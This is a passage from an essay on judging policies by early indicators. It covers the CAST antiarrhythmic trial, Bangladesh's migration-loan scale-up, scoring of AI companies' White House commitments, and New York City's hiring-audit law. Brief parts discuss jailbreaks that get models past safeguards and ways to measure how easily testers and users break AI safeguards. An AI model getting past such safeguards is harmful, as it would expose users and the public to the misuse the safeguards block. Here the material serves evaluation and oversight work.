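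Nobody had yet shown that suppressing the extra beats saved lives. The sponsor's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, describes a pilot study that began in 1982 and compared four drugs with a placebo in 500 patients, to see whether any could reduce the extra beats effectively and safely. The pilot's results led to a full trial, which began enrolling patients in 1987 and counted deaths.

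The investigators first gave each patient a drug to see whether it suppressed the extra beats. It did so for 1,727 of the 2,309 patients, and only these went on to the main trial, which randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo (*Preliminary report*, 1989). Every patient on a drug in the main trial had therefore already responded well by the measure doctors were using.

Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on a placebo (3.0%). The death rate was 2.5 times as high on the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on a placebo.

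Patients who have had heart attacks sometimes die, so a single doctor could not have told an extra death caused by the drugs from bad luck. At the trial's death rates, a doctor with 20 such patients would expect one or two deaths in ten months if they took the drugs, and about one in 17 months if they took a placebo. The drug companies had data on more than 3,000 patients, but *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) reports that these data had given no indication of the danger. Only a randomised comparison with a placebo revealed it.

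### Why a good predictor can mislead

The extra beats did predict death, but it was a mistake to infer that a drug which removed them would also remove the risk. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) gives two requirements for a valid surrogate. It must correlate strongly with the final result. The treatment's effect on it must also capture the treatment's whole net effect on that result, and many measures that meet the first requirement fail this one.

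One reason is that a treatment can affect the final result by another path. There were 4.7 more deaths per 100 patients on the drugs than on the placebo, so if suppressing the beats did any good, the drugs must have done even more harm in some other way. Deaths from irregular heartbeats were higher on the drugs than on a placebo (43 against 16), and so were deaths from other heart causes (17 against 5), for reasons the investigators did not know.

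A hidden common cause can produce the same mistake. A badly damaged heart may beat irregularly and be more likely to fail. If so, the irregular beats are a sign of the damage, and stopping them does not repair it. The same problem arises on websites. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that a change to a site could increase short-term engagement while reducing the number of users who stay in the long run. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox. Some newer methods, including the one in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), aim to correct for hidden common causes, but they need further assumptions.

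Averages can also hide a mismatch between the patients whose measure improves and those who are at risk. A drug might suppress extra beats mainly in patients whose beats were harmless, and do little for those whose beats were dangerous. On average, the measure would improve and would still predict death, but nobody would live longer. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* recounts three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for spotting a misleading surrogate: whether the treatment might do harm by another path, whether a common cause might explain the correlation, and whether there might be such a mismatch. If the answer to all three is "probably not", an evaluator can have more confidence in the measure, though this remains a judgement.

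For these reasons, a surrogate that predicts how patients will fare may not predict which treatment is better. In cancer trials, patients whose tumours shrink live longer than those whose tumours do not. But DeMets and colleagues describe a review of 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack a tumour, in which tumour shrinkage was a mediocre guide to which drug was better. The correlation between shrinking more tumours and extending life more was only 0.57, with a confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.89.

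Trials have validated blood pressure as a surrogate for drugs that lower it, but DeMets and colleagues warn that a surrogate that works for one class of drugs may fail for another, or even for another drug in the same class. Extending an unfavourable result to new cases also relies on the comparability assumption. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors went too far when they took the trial's result as a reason to avoid flecainide in many heart conditions the trial had not studied.

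Within a few years, cardiologists rarely used surrogates, and large trials that measured what happened to patients had become the norm, according to a summary published by the National Academies. Researchers in other fields of medicine could not afford such trials and kept arguing for surrogates. Regulators still give some drugs accelerated approval based on surrogate evidence.

### Choosing a leading indicator

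GAIN and the heart drugs suggest four rules for choosing an early measure. The first is that the measure should lie on the causal path from the intervention to the final result. Careful AI companies may well publish longer safety reports than careless ones, but a law requiring long reports from every company need not make any of them careful. Report length would then be like the extra heartbeats, a sign of something that the law leaves unchanged. A written theory of change makes it easier to see whether a measure is on the path.

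The measure should also be hard to change without also changing the result. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that uses clicks on an advertisement to predict sales. The advertisements in its past data were informative, so people who clicked were often interested in buying. If the company tries a clickbait advertisement, clicks go up but sales do not. Adding a second measure, such as the time people spend on the website, reduces the error because clickbait is less likely to raise both. Using several tests likewise makes it harder for a school to raise its scores by teaching to the test. People may also game a measure once they know others will judge them by it.

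The hours that outside testers need to break an AI safeguard would be a poor indicator if the testers always used the same tricks, because a developer could block those tricks and leave the safeguard weak against others. An evaluator could let the testers choose their own methods, and also count how often real users get past the safeguard.

The best check on a measure is whether past interventions that improved it also improved the result. It is not enough that people or companies with better scores had better results, since that was true of the extra heartbeats. Ideally the evaluator would check many interventions, because a single mismatch may be chance. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* demonstrates this with simulated trials of cancer screening in which advanced-stage cancer was a valid surrogate for deaths. The trials detected an effect on the surrogate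 76% of the time but on deaths only 37% of the time, because deaths were rarer. So a trial that finds an effect on the surrogate and none on deaths does not prove the surrogate invalid. The heart drugs were a much clearer failure, because extra heartbeats fell but deaths rose by too much to be chance.

Finally, the evaluator should report the measure with its error, including how far similar forecasts have missed in the past. The GAIN estimate after two quarters had a standard error of 0.3 points but was wrong by 3.1. If two-quarter estimates had typically missed by 3 points in ten earlier programmes, 3 points would be a far more realistic margin to report than 0.3. An evaluator with no earlier programmes for comparison should say so, and should not present the standard error as the full uncertainty.

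### When the final event has never happened

Athey and colleagues note that surrogates can make an estimate much more precise when the final result is rare, because the early measure varies a lot even when the result hardly does. For example, near-misses between aircraft are far more common than crashes, so a change in near-misses is easier to detect. But someone must first have recorded enough crashes to learn how the two are related.

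Suppose an evaluator used the surrogate index to predict an AI catastrophe that has never occurred. The late result would be zero in every past case, so the index would predict zero for companies with strong safeguards and companies with weak ones alike. The method would therefore estimate that every safety policy has no effect, with a standard error of zero.

Comparability is the assumption that fails here. The other two could hold in principle, since the comparison might be fair and a policy might work entirely through the safeguards that the evaluator measures. But the past data contain no catastrophes, so assuming that the old relationship still holds would mean assuming that a catastrophe will never happen, which is the point in dispute. Comparability also requires the early measures in the new group to fall within the range of the past data. An AI model with capabilities that no earlier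 model had would fall outside that range, so past data would be a poor guide to it even if a few catastrophes had occurred.

An evaluator can still use the method for a later result that does happen, such as successful fraud with the help of an AI model. With enough records, the evaluator could learn whether safeguards that take longer to break are followed by less fraud, and use this to estimate how much fraud a new rule will prevent. Extending the estimate to the risk of a biological attack would also require assuming that safeguards which stop fraudsters stop people trying to build weapons. No past data can test that assumption, so the evaluator should report the estimate for fraud, with its error, separately from any judgement about attacks.

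## Scaling up and then stopping: seasonal migration grants in Bangladesh

When an intervention fails, measuring its early steps can help show where it went wrong. In 2017 the charity Evidence Action offered small travel loans to about 158,000 poor households in northern Bangladesh through its No Lean Season programme, nearly ten times as many as the year before. In two earlier trials, such offers had led many more families to send someone away to work, and had left them better off. This time researchers detected no effect. Because they had measured the intermediate steps, they could see that the programme had failed at an early one.

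In the Rangpur region, people call the hungry weeks before the main rice harvest *monga*. Farm work is scarce, wages are low and food is expensive. About a third of poor households cope by sending someone, usually a man, to work in a city or in a farming area with a different harvest time. Others cannot pay the fare, or dare not pay it in case he finds no job. The programme's theory of change had four steps:

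1. A poor household receives an offer of money for the fare and a few days' food.
2. The household sends a worker who would otherwise have stayed at home.
3. The worker finds a job and earns more than he would have in the village.
4. His family eats better.

A family that would have sent someone anyway gains little from a small loan, so nearly all the benefit depends on families that send someone only because of the offer. Researchers call the first group regular migrants and the second induced migrants. Nobody can tell which group a particular family belongs to, but researchers can estimate the share of induced migrants by comparing villages that receive offers with villages that do not.

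### From 1,900 households to 158,000

Bryan, Chowdhury and Mobarak ran the first trial in 2008 with 1,900 households in 100 villages (*Underinvestment in a Profitable Technology*, 2014). All the households owned less than half an acre of land and had missed meals in the previous hungry season. In 68 randomly chosen villages, they offered each household 600 taka (about $8.50) if it sent someone away to work. The money was a gift in some villages and an interest-free loan in others. Households in another 16 villages received only information about jobs and wages, and those in the last 16 received nothing.

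Of the households offered money, 58% sent a migrant, compared with 36% of the others, a difference of 22 percentage points. Gifts and loans worked about equally well, and information alone had no effect. Consumption rose by an average of 7% across all households offered money. If the whole gain went to the 22% that migrated because of the offer, their consumption rose by about 32% (7 ÷ 0.22), which is in line with the researchers' estimate of 30–35%. A year later, with no new offer, migration was still 9 percentage points higher in the villages that had received offers, which suggests that many families thought the trip had been worthwhile.

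GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, reviewed the later trials in *Conditional Subsidies for Seasonal Labor Migration in Northern Bangladesh* (2017). A 2013 trial did not increase migration, possibly because of political unrest. In 2014, researchers offered cash to about 14% of eligible households in some villages and about 70% in others. Migration rose by 25 percentage points in the first group and 40 in the second. The larger rise may be because people like to travel with their neighbours. Household income rose by 11% in the first group and 9% in the second, so the extra migration did not bring in more income per household.

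Evidence Action planned a randomised trial of the enlarged programme for the 2017 season. In February 2017, GiveWell wrote in *Why we're considering No Lean Season as a potential 2017 top charity* (2017) that the existing evidence might justify a recommendation before the results came in. GiveWell (2017) added the programme to its top charities in November. It estimated that a donation would do about five times as much good as giving the money directly to poor people, assuming the enlarged programme would have 80% of the effect seen in the most successful villages of 2014, or about 32 points. Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with GiveWell, lists an $11.5 million grant that followed from the recommendation.

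### The trial at scale

A local microfinance organisation made the loans through its branches. Researchers randomly chose which branches would take part, and then which villages near those branches would receive offers. In 2008 the evaluation team had approached households itself, and in 2014 it had closely supervised the people who did. This time it did neither, to see how the programme would normally run.

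Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues (2018), in *No Lean Season 2017 summary of results*, reported that migration was 0.9 percentage points higher in villages with offers than in villages whose branch made none, with a standard error of 3.6 points. They found no clear effect on calories, food spending or income. The trial was large enough to rule out a rise in migration of 22 points, let alone 40, but not a small rise or fall.

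Evidence Action repeated the trial in 2018. Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues (2023) analysed both years in *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale*. To allow a fair comparison with the earlier trials, the table's migration figures for 2017 and 2018 cover only the two districts where those trials took place.

| Trial | Eligible households offered money in each village | Extra migration (percentage points) | Income or consumption |
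|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 14% | 22 | Consumption up 7% |
| 2014, few offers | 14% | 25 | Income up 11% |
| 2014, many offers | 70% | 40 | Income up 9% |
| 2017 | All | 4 (could be chance) | No detectable change |
| 2018 | All | 12 | No detectable change |

### Where the chain broke

If researchers had measured only food and income in 2017, Evidence Action would have known that something was wrong but not what. The migrants might have found no work, or so many might have arrived at once that wages fell. The remedy for either would have been better information about jobs or a smaller programme. But researchers also measured migration and found that hardly any more people had left, so there were almost no extra wages to bring home. With so few additional migrants, the 2017 trial could not be used to test whether migration still raised incomes.

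The 2018 trial could not settle this question either. In the early trials, people induced to migrate earned nearly 50% more than they otherwise would have. If that still held, a 12-percentage-point increase in migration would have raised average earnings by about 6%, or 116 taka on the control group's average of 1,933. The standard error was 205 taka, so the trial could not have reliably distinguished a gain of that size from chance.

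Evidence Action could not have found the fault from its loan records, because they included borrowers who would have sent a migrant anyway. In 2017, 91% of borrowers sent a migrant, up from 66% in 2008, which looks like an improvement. In 2018, 41% of eligible households took a loan and sent a migrant, almost the same as the 42% in 2008, even though the offers induced far less migration than they had in 2008.

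### Why so few extra people left

Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues (2019) favoured a lending target as the explanation in *Lessons learned from a scaleup of a seasonal migration RCT in Bangladesh*. The organisers expected to find 72,000 eligible households and set a target of about 40,000 loans. That was 56% of the expected households, enough for the third who migrate every year plus the 22% whom an offer might induce to migrate. Loan officers then found 150,000 eligible households, but local regulations kept the target at 40,000, which was now only 27% of eligible households. Loan officers could therefore meet the target by lending only to households that would have migrated anyway.

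Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Most officers hit their target almost exactly, and total lending levelled off at 40,000 loans. An unusually high share of borrowers had migrated before. According to GiveWell, officers went back to only 20% of the households that had first said they were not interested, yet 60% of those they revisited accepted. These reluctant households may have been the ones the programme was meant for.

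But the researchers thought of this explanation only after seeing the results, and in their 2018 summary Bryan and colleagues called the evidence for all their explanations weak. The second trial was a better test, because Evidence Action dropped the targets and told officers to look for people who needed a loan to travel. Lending rose to nearly 90,000 loans, and the effect in the two original districts rose from 4 points to 12. This is encouraging for the explanation but far from conclusive, because the standard errors were 5 and 4 points, so the improvement could be chance. It could also be due to the eligibility rules, which Evidence Action had tightened again.

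Mitchell and colleagues argue that officers still favoured regular migrants in 2018 because officers who made few loans were unlikely to keep their jobs. Only about half of eligible households remembered being offered a loan, and those with a recent history of migration were more likely to remember. From this they estimate that officers put nearly twice as much effort into regular migrants as into induced ones. But the estimate uses memory to measure effort, and people already planning a trip may be better at remembering a travel loan.

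The researchers also tested several rival explanations:

- Looser eligibility rules in 2017 might have let in the wrong households, but the offers had no detectable effect on households that met the old rules either.
- Migrants might have crowded each other out of jobs. If so, migration should have fallen in villages without offers that lay among villages with them. The first analysis hinted at such a fall, but the fuller one found little effect, and if anything a small rise.
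- People had become less poor, and average calorie consumption was nearly 25% higher in 2018 than in 2008. But when Mitchell and colleagues reweighted the 2008 results to match the households of 2018, the predicted effect was still 21.9 points.
- Floods were severe in 2017. Wetter villages responded only slightly less to the offers, a difference that could be chance. This is weaker evidence than the rest, because 2008 was unusually dry and both later years were wet, which left few similar villages to compare.

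None of these explains the results in the six districts that Evidence Action added when it expanded. Offers there had no detectable effect in 2018, although the districts adjoin the original two and their households had similar incomes and migration histories. Poor delivery does not easily explain the difference between old and new districts, since households' memories of the offers followed much the same pattern in both. In all eight districts combined, the effect was indistinguishable from zero in both years.

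### The decision to stop

Karen Levy, who worked at Evidence Action, explains in WJCT's *Why This Charity Has Stopped Asking For Money* that the organisation had vowed to test its programmes at every stage and shut down any that had no impact. In November 2018 it stopped raising money but kept this programme running on the funds it had, to find out from the second trial whether the changes had worked.

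GiveWell took the programme off its list that year. In *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status*, it explained that it had halved the effect it expected to about 16 points, from 80% to 40% of the best 2014 figure. This was a defensible response to one large, recent failure after two successes, but the new estimate was still too high. The 2018 trial found an effect of 12 points in the original districts and none in the new ones.

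In February 2019, Evidence Action heard allegations that its local partner had tried to bribe the government agency that approved the programme, and it ended the partnership. Outside investigators could not corroborate any bribe, though the partner gave them limited cooperation. Finding a new partner and rebuilding would have taken one to two years. Evidence Action decided its time and money would do more good elsewhere, as it explained in *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program*.

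Evidence Action announced the closure before the results of the second trial were available. According to GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season*, the loss of the partner was the deciding factor. A month before the allegations, a truck accident at a brick kiln had killed 13 people, five of them from households in the programme, including four boys aged 15 to 17. Evidence Action said the accident did not drive the decision.

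The trial contributed to the programme's end by leaving Evidence Action with much less reason to rebuild when the partnership collapsed. The charity was careful not to claim that migration subsidies do not work, and its *Exited Programs* still describes their cost-effectiveness as unclear. It could stop without resolving that uncertainty because it only had to judge that it had better uses for the money.

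### Evidence for an effect and evidence for scaling it

The early trials were good evidence that an offer can increase migration when a small, closely supervised team makes it. Expanding the programme also depended on loan officers with little supervision reaching the right families, people in new districts responding in the same way, and employers being able to absorb more workers. Only the last of these assumptions held up well, and the 2008 trial could not have tested any of them.

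Other programmes have often disappointed when scaled up. The Economist's *More is less* describes how a charity in Kenya improved pupils' test scores by hiring teachers on fixed-term contracts. When the government did the same across the country, a political backlash led to a promise of union representation for those teachers, and the reform had no effect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by the economist Eva Vivalt, who found that larger development programmes tend to have smaller effects. Given this evidence, GiveWell's original discount of 20% looks too small.

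Evidence Action learned this because it planned the test before it expanded and left some branches without loans for comparison. If it had offered loans everywhere at once, its records would have shown tens of thousands of poor families borrowing money and sending workers to the city, but not how many would have sent them anyway. The planning had two weaknesses. GiveWell made its recommendation less than a year before the results, when donors could have committed part of the money and waited for them. And the promise to close programmes with no impact did not cover one that achieved 12 points when its backers had hoped for 32.

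The timing also made the programme unusually easy to test. Families decide whether to send someone within weeks of an offer, so a survey in January can measure the effect of loans made in September. The hungry season returns every year, so Evidence Action could change the programme and test it again 12 months later. With thousands of households in hundreds of villages, researchers could also distinguish a failed programme from bad luck.

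## Counting compliance: the White House commitments and New York City's hiring-tool law

Evidence Action could tell that its loans had barely changed migration because researchers also surveyed villages that were not offered loans. Nobody arranged such a comparison for the first major promises that AI companies made to a government. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments.

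Without a comparison group, the obvious way to evaluate such a policy is to list the actions companies are supposed to take and count how many have taken them. This is quick and easy, but the count can be hard to interpret. A company may have kept a promise without publishing proof, and nobody knows how many employers New York City's law on hiring software covers.

### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

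The signatories promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. Much of the wording is vague. For example, the companies committed to "empowering trust and safety teams" without explaining what that would involve.

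Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored all 16 companies on each one, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). The average was 54% in the published conference version, though Wang and colleagues had reported 52% in an earlier version. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals these can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score for this commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

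### What a zero means

A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers could not find enough public evidence that it had done what it promised. A company with a zero might have done nothing, or it might have done the work without disclosing it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and they had a good reason not to publish details of their weight security, which could help a thief.

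As with the withheld records in Ghana, missing evidence means little if outsiders would rarely see any even when a company complied. If, for illustration, 60% of the companies had a programme to catch employees who might steal model weights, and one in ten of those publicly mentioned it, a company that scored zero would still have a 57% chance of having one. A zero for public reporting counts much more heavily against a company, because a report that nobody can find does not fulfil a promise to publish one.

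However, companies can evidently disclose something about weight security, since at least one had satisfied each of the three indicators for it. Secrecy therefore does not fully excuse a lack of disclosure. Only Anthropic mentioned a programme against insider threats.

Some scores depend more on what a company sells than on how it behaves. Several signatories develop few or no models, so they have few weights to protect. The commitment to label AI-generated audio and images had the highest average score of the eight, 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models automatically got full marks. The eight companies that do make them averaged about 84%.

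A yes-or-no indicator for internal red-teaming gives a company the same point for one week of testing as for six months, so even a correctly awarded point can hide a weak effort. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* recounted a whistleblower's claim that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week.

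### The missing baseline

OpenAI scored 83% at the end of 2024, but nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the score does not show what the commitments changed. They changed little if OpenAI would already have scored 80% in June 2023, but may have changed a lot if it would have scored 40%. All 16 companies published information about what their models can do, which a company that wants to sell a model has good reason to do anyway. All 16 also earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum, because they belonged to a consortium that a US government agency had set up.

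Researchers could try to rebuild a baseline from archived web pages, but this would be laborious because companies often take old documents down. Even with a baseline, they could measure only the change over time, not how much of it the commitments caused. Customers, journalists and European legislators were pressing the same companies in the same months, and too few leading American developers had refused to sign to form a good comparison group.

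Comparing signatories with each other does not solve the problem. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and they averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The forum publishes technical reports intended partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments, so it may have raised its members' scores. But companies that already did this kind of work had the most reason to join. The July 2023 text also named models made by four of the six, so its promises suited them better than they suited Salesforce or Palantir.

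A little of the gap comes from the scoring itself, because Wang and colleagues awarded one of the information-sharing points largely for belonging to the forum. That point is worth only 3.3 percentage points of the 34-point gap. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and comparing their scores before and after joining would have been a better test of whether membership helps, but again nobody had scored them before they joined.

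### A transparency score that fell

Two of the study's four authors, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also work on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which does have earlier scores. It rates developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about building, testing and distributing their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then dropped to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, presents the drop as companies becoming less transparent.

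*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also replaced the 100 indicators used in the first two years with a new set. It scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and all three did badly. Without them, the 2025 average would be 5 points higher, at about 46. In 2024 all 14 companies submitted reports about themselves, but in 2025 the researchers had to find the information for six of the 13 companies. Companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher.

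The index itself contributed to the 2024 peak, because companies used their submissions to publish new information on an average of about 17 indicators each. This was a real gain in transparency, but it depended on companies continuing to take part.

Scores also fell at companies that the researchers had rated in both years. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6. But the questions also changed between the two years. The best evidence of a real decline is that some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before, which the change in questions can't explain. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used to train its model and how much carbon the training emitted, but in 2025 it did not. Developers probably did become less transparent, though by less than 18 points.

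If the researchers had scored the same companies on both lists for one year, they could have separated the two effects. Even that comparison would measure only disclosure, and a developer can become more secretive while making its models safer. Rankings also depend heavily on the questions. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in the index's history, but only 53% on the White House commitments.

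### A law that employers apply to themselves

New York City's Local Law 144 is binding, which should make compliance easier to count. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software to screen candidates have had to get an independent auditor to test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the software. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and race. For example, if it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is grounds for further investigation, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Its theory of change is that once the results are public, applicants will avoid biased tools and employers will switch to fairer ones.

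For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search for audit reports and notices to candidates in late 2023, as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found 18 reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The 5% figure doesn't measure compliance, because the law covers software only if an employer relies on it heavily, for instance by giving its score more weight than any other criterion. Employers judge this for themselves, so if two use the same product, only one may have to audit it. Eighteen reports would mean 90% compliance if the law covered 20 of the 391 employers, but 9% if it covered 200.

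Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An outsider who finds no audit cannot call its absence a violation without knowing whether the law applies to the employer. The employer may use no such software, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted the audit somewhere obscure, or have disliked the result and kept it private. Consumer Reports wrote to employers on the researchers' behalf. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, but nobody outside the companies could check whether they were right.

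A larger count did not solve this, because the number of companies that should have had an audit was still unknown. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for all public audits up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a public audit.

The students' experience was more informative about the law's theory of change. They clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average and often still found nothing. None of the 13 distinct reports they found explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. Applicants are unlikely to avoid biased software if trained searchers cannot find out which software is biased. As with the travel loans in Bangladesh, an early step had failed, and researchers could see this without data on the final result.

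### Auditing the enforcers

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary of the findings, reports that the city agency had reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the right agency.

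The 32 companies were an odd sample. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the companies came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The agency was therefore checking only employers that had already posted something, and would have missed any that ignored the law altogether.

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It relied mainly on complaints and received very few. But applicants seldom know whether software has screened them, and most callers who tried to complain would have reached the wrong office, so the agency could expect few complaints whether or not employers obeyed the law. It accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, but declined to look into why so few people complain or to set up a way of finding violations without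 complaints.

### Hoops and smoking guns

Depending on the claim, each of these counts can serve as a hoop test, which a claim must pass to remain viable, or as a smoking-gun test, which strongly confirms a claim that passes.

| What people counted | Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that publish what their models can do | They keep their promise to report capabilities | Hoop | All 16 pass |
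| Companies that describe how they protect model weights | They protect their weights | Smoking gun | 5 of 16 give at least some evidence |
| Average transparency score | Developers became less transparent | Hoop | Passes, but the measure also changed |
| Bias audits on employers' websites | The law led these employers to audit their software | Smoking gun | 18 of 391 have one |
| Impact ratios in the posted audits | Hiring software meets the 0.8 rule of thumb | Hoop | 377 of 386 ratios pass |
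| Problems the city found in 32 companies' audits | The city can spot violations | Hoop | Fails, with 1 found against at least 17 |

The 18 audits are better evidence of cause and effect than anything in the White House study. Few employers would post a bias audit in the form that Local Law 144 prescribes without the law, so it must have caused some auditing. A company's web page about its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, is good evidence that the bounty exists. It is only weak evidence that the commitments worked, because the company might have set up the bounty without them.

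The evidence that the city failed is also fairly conclusive. Some of the 17 potential problems may turn out to be harmless, but competent reviewers would be very unlikely to find only one where others had found 17.

### How measures get gamed

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but people who work in the auditing industry told researchers in a companion study that many hiring tools, if not most, score below that. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Another employer took down an audit with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

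Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half get bad results. If all 50 employers with good results post them but only two of the others do, 96% of the posted audits will show good results. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers behaved this way, but their figures are what one would expect if they did.

Employers with biased software also have a motive not to post an audit, since breaking the law may be safer for them. The fine for not posting one is at most $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year, and enforcement is weak. A posted ratio of 0.7 could help someone win a discrimination case that costs the employer far more.

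The psychologist Donald Campbell and the economist Charles Goodhart both observed decades ago that measures become less reliable once people use them to make decisions. This can happen even when nobody falsifies anything. An employer can avoid New York City's law by giving its software slightly less weight than some other criterion, while hiring much as before. Similarly, Transformer reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta had bug bounty programmes that technically complied with their promise but excluded important problems such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards.

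Wang and colleagues avoided some of this because they published their 30 indicators only after the period they were scoring. Companies could tailor their behavior to the wording of the commitments, but they couldn't know how the researchers would interpret it. A second round of scoring would lose that advantage because companies could now tailor their behavior to the published indicators.

It is not always clear what counts as gaming. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using screening software for New York City jobs to comply with the law. This removes any bias the software introduced. But the people who now read the applications may be more or less biased than the software, and no law requires an employer to publish an audit of them.

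### Making silence informative

Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also recommend that governments fit commitments to what each company does, so that a company that does not make images gets no points for labelling them. They want companies to report publicly, perhaps six months after signing, on what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its actions to its commitments, and California's SB 53 has since made some safety reporting mandatory for frontier developers.

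Companies are poor judges of what they would have done anyway, since they have an interest in the answer. A dated report on their practices at the time of signing would be more useful, because outsiders could compare it with later reports. Publishing details of weight security is risky, but an independent auditor could confirm that a company has an insider-threat programme without describing how it works.

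Wright and colleagues would base the law's coverage of hiring software on what a tool does, such as scoring or ranking applicants, regardless of how much weight an employer claims to give it. They would also collect the audits in one public repository in a standard format. A minimum impact ratio would give employers a reason to fix biased software as well as report on it, and some legal protection for employers who publish their audits would reduce the temptation to hide bad results.

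Even then, an employer with no audit in the repository might not use such software. The city could remove this ambiguity by requiring every large employer to declare each year whether it does. Anyone could then see that an employer that filed nothing was breaking the law.

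## Checking a theory of change: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Counting the promises a company has kept does not show what those promises changed. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to answer that harder question about its own Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). It explained how it had expected the policy to reduce risk, judged which parts of that theory had worked, and released a rewritten policy, version 3.0, on the same day.

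Anthropic adopted the original policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes it as the first frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards they trigger. For example, if a model could help someone make dangerous weapons, Anthropic had to add stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. The policy grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because the models that would need them were still several generations away.

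| Expected mechanism | How Anthropic expected it to work | Anthropic's verdict in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal pressure | Staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and so build them faster | Worked |
| Imitation | Other developers would adopt similar policies, which could become industry standards and then law | Worked |
| Agreement about risk | When a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act | Mostly failed |
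| Government action | Once models needed safeguards that no company could build alone, governments would see the danger and help | Much slower than hoped |

One way to check a theory like this is contribution analysis, which John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, developed around 2000. The evaluator writes out the chain, gathers evidence for each link and tests whether other causes could have produced each result. Where the account is weak, the evaluator looks for more evidence or revises the theory. Mayne would accept that a policy contributed to a result if the organisation carried it out as planned, the expected steps followed, and other causes do not fully explain those steps. The other causes may still have been necessary.

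### Pressure inside the company

Anthropic's clearest success is a set of classifiers, which are separate models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers and block material on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic built them to meet its ASL-3 standard and switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

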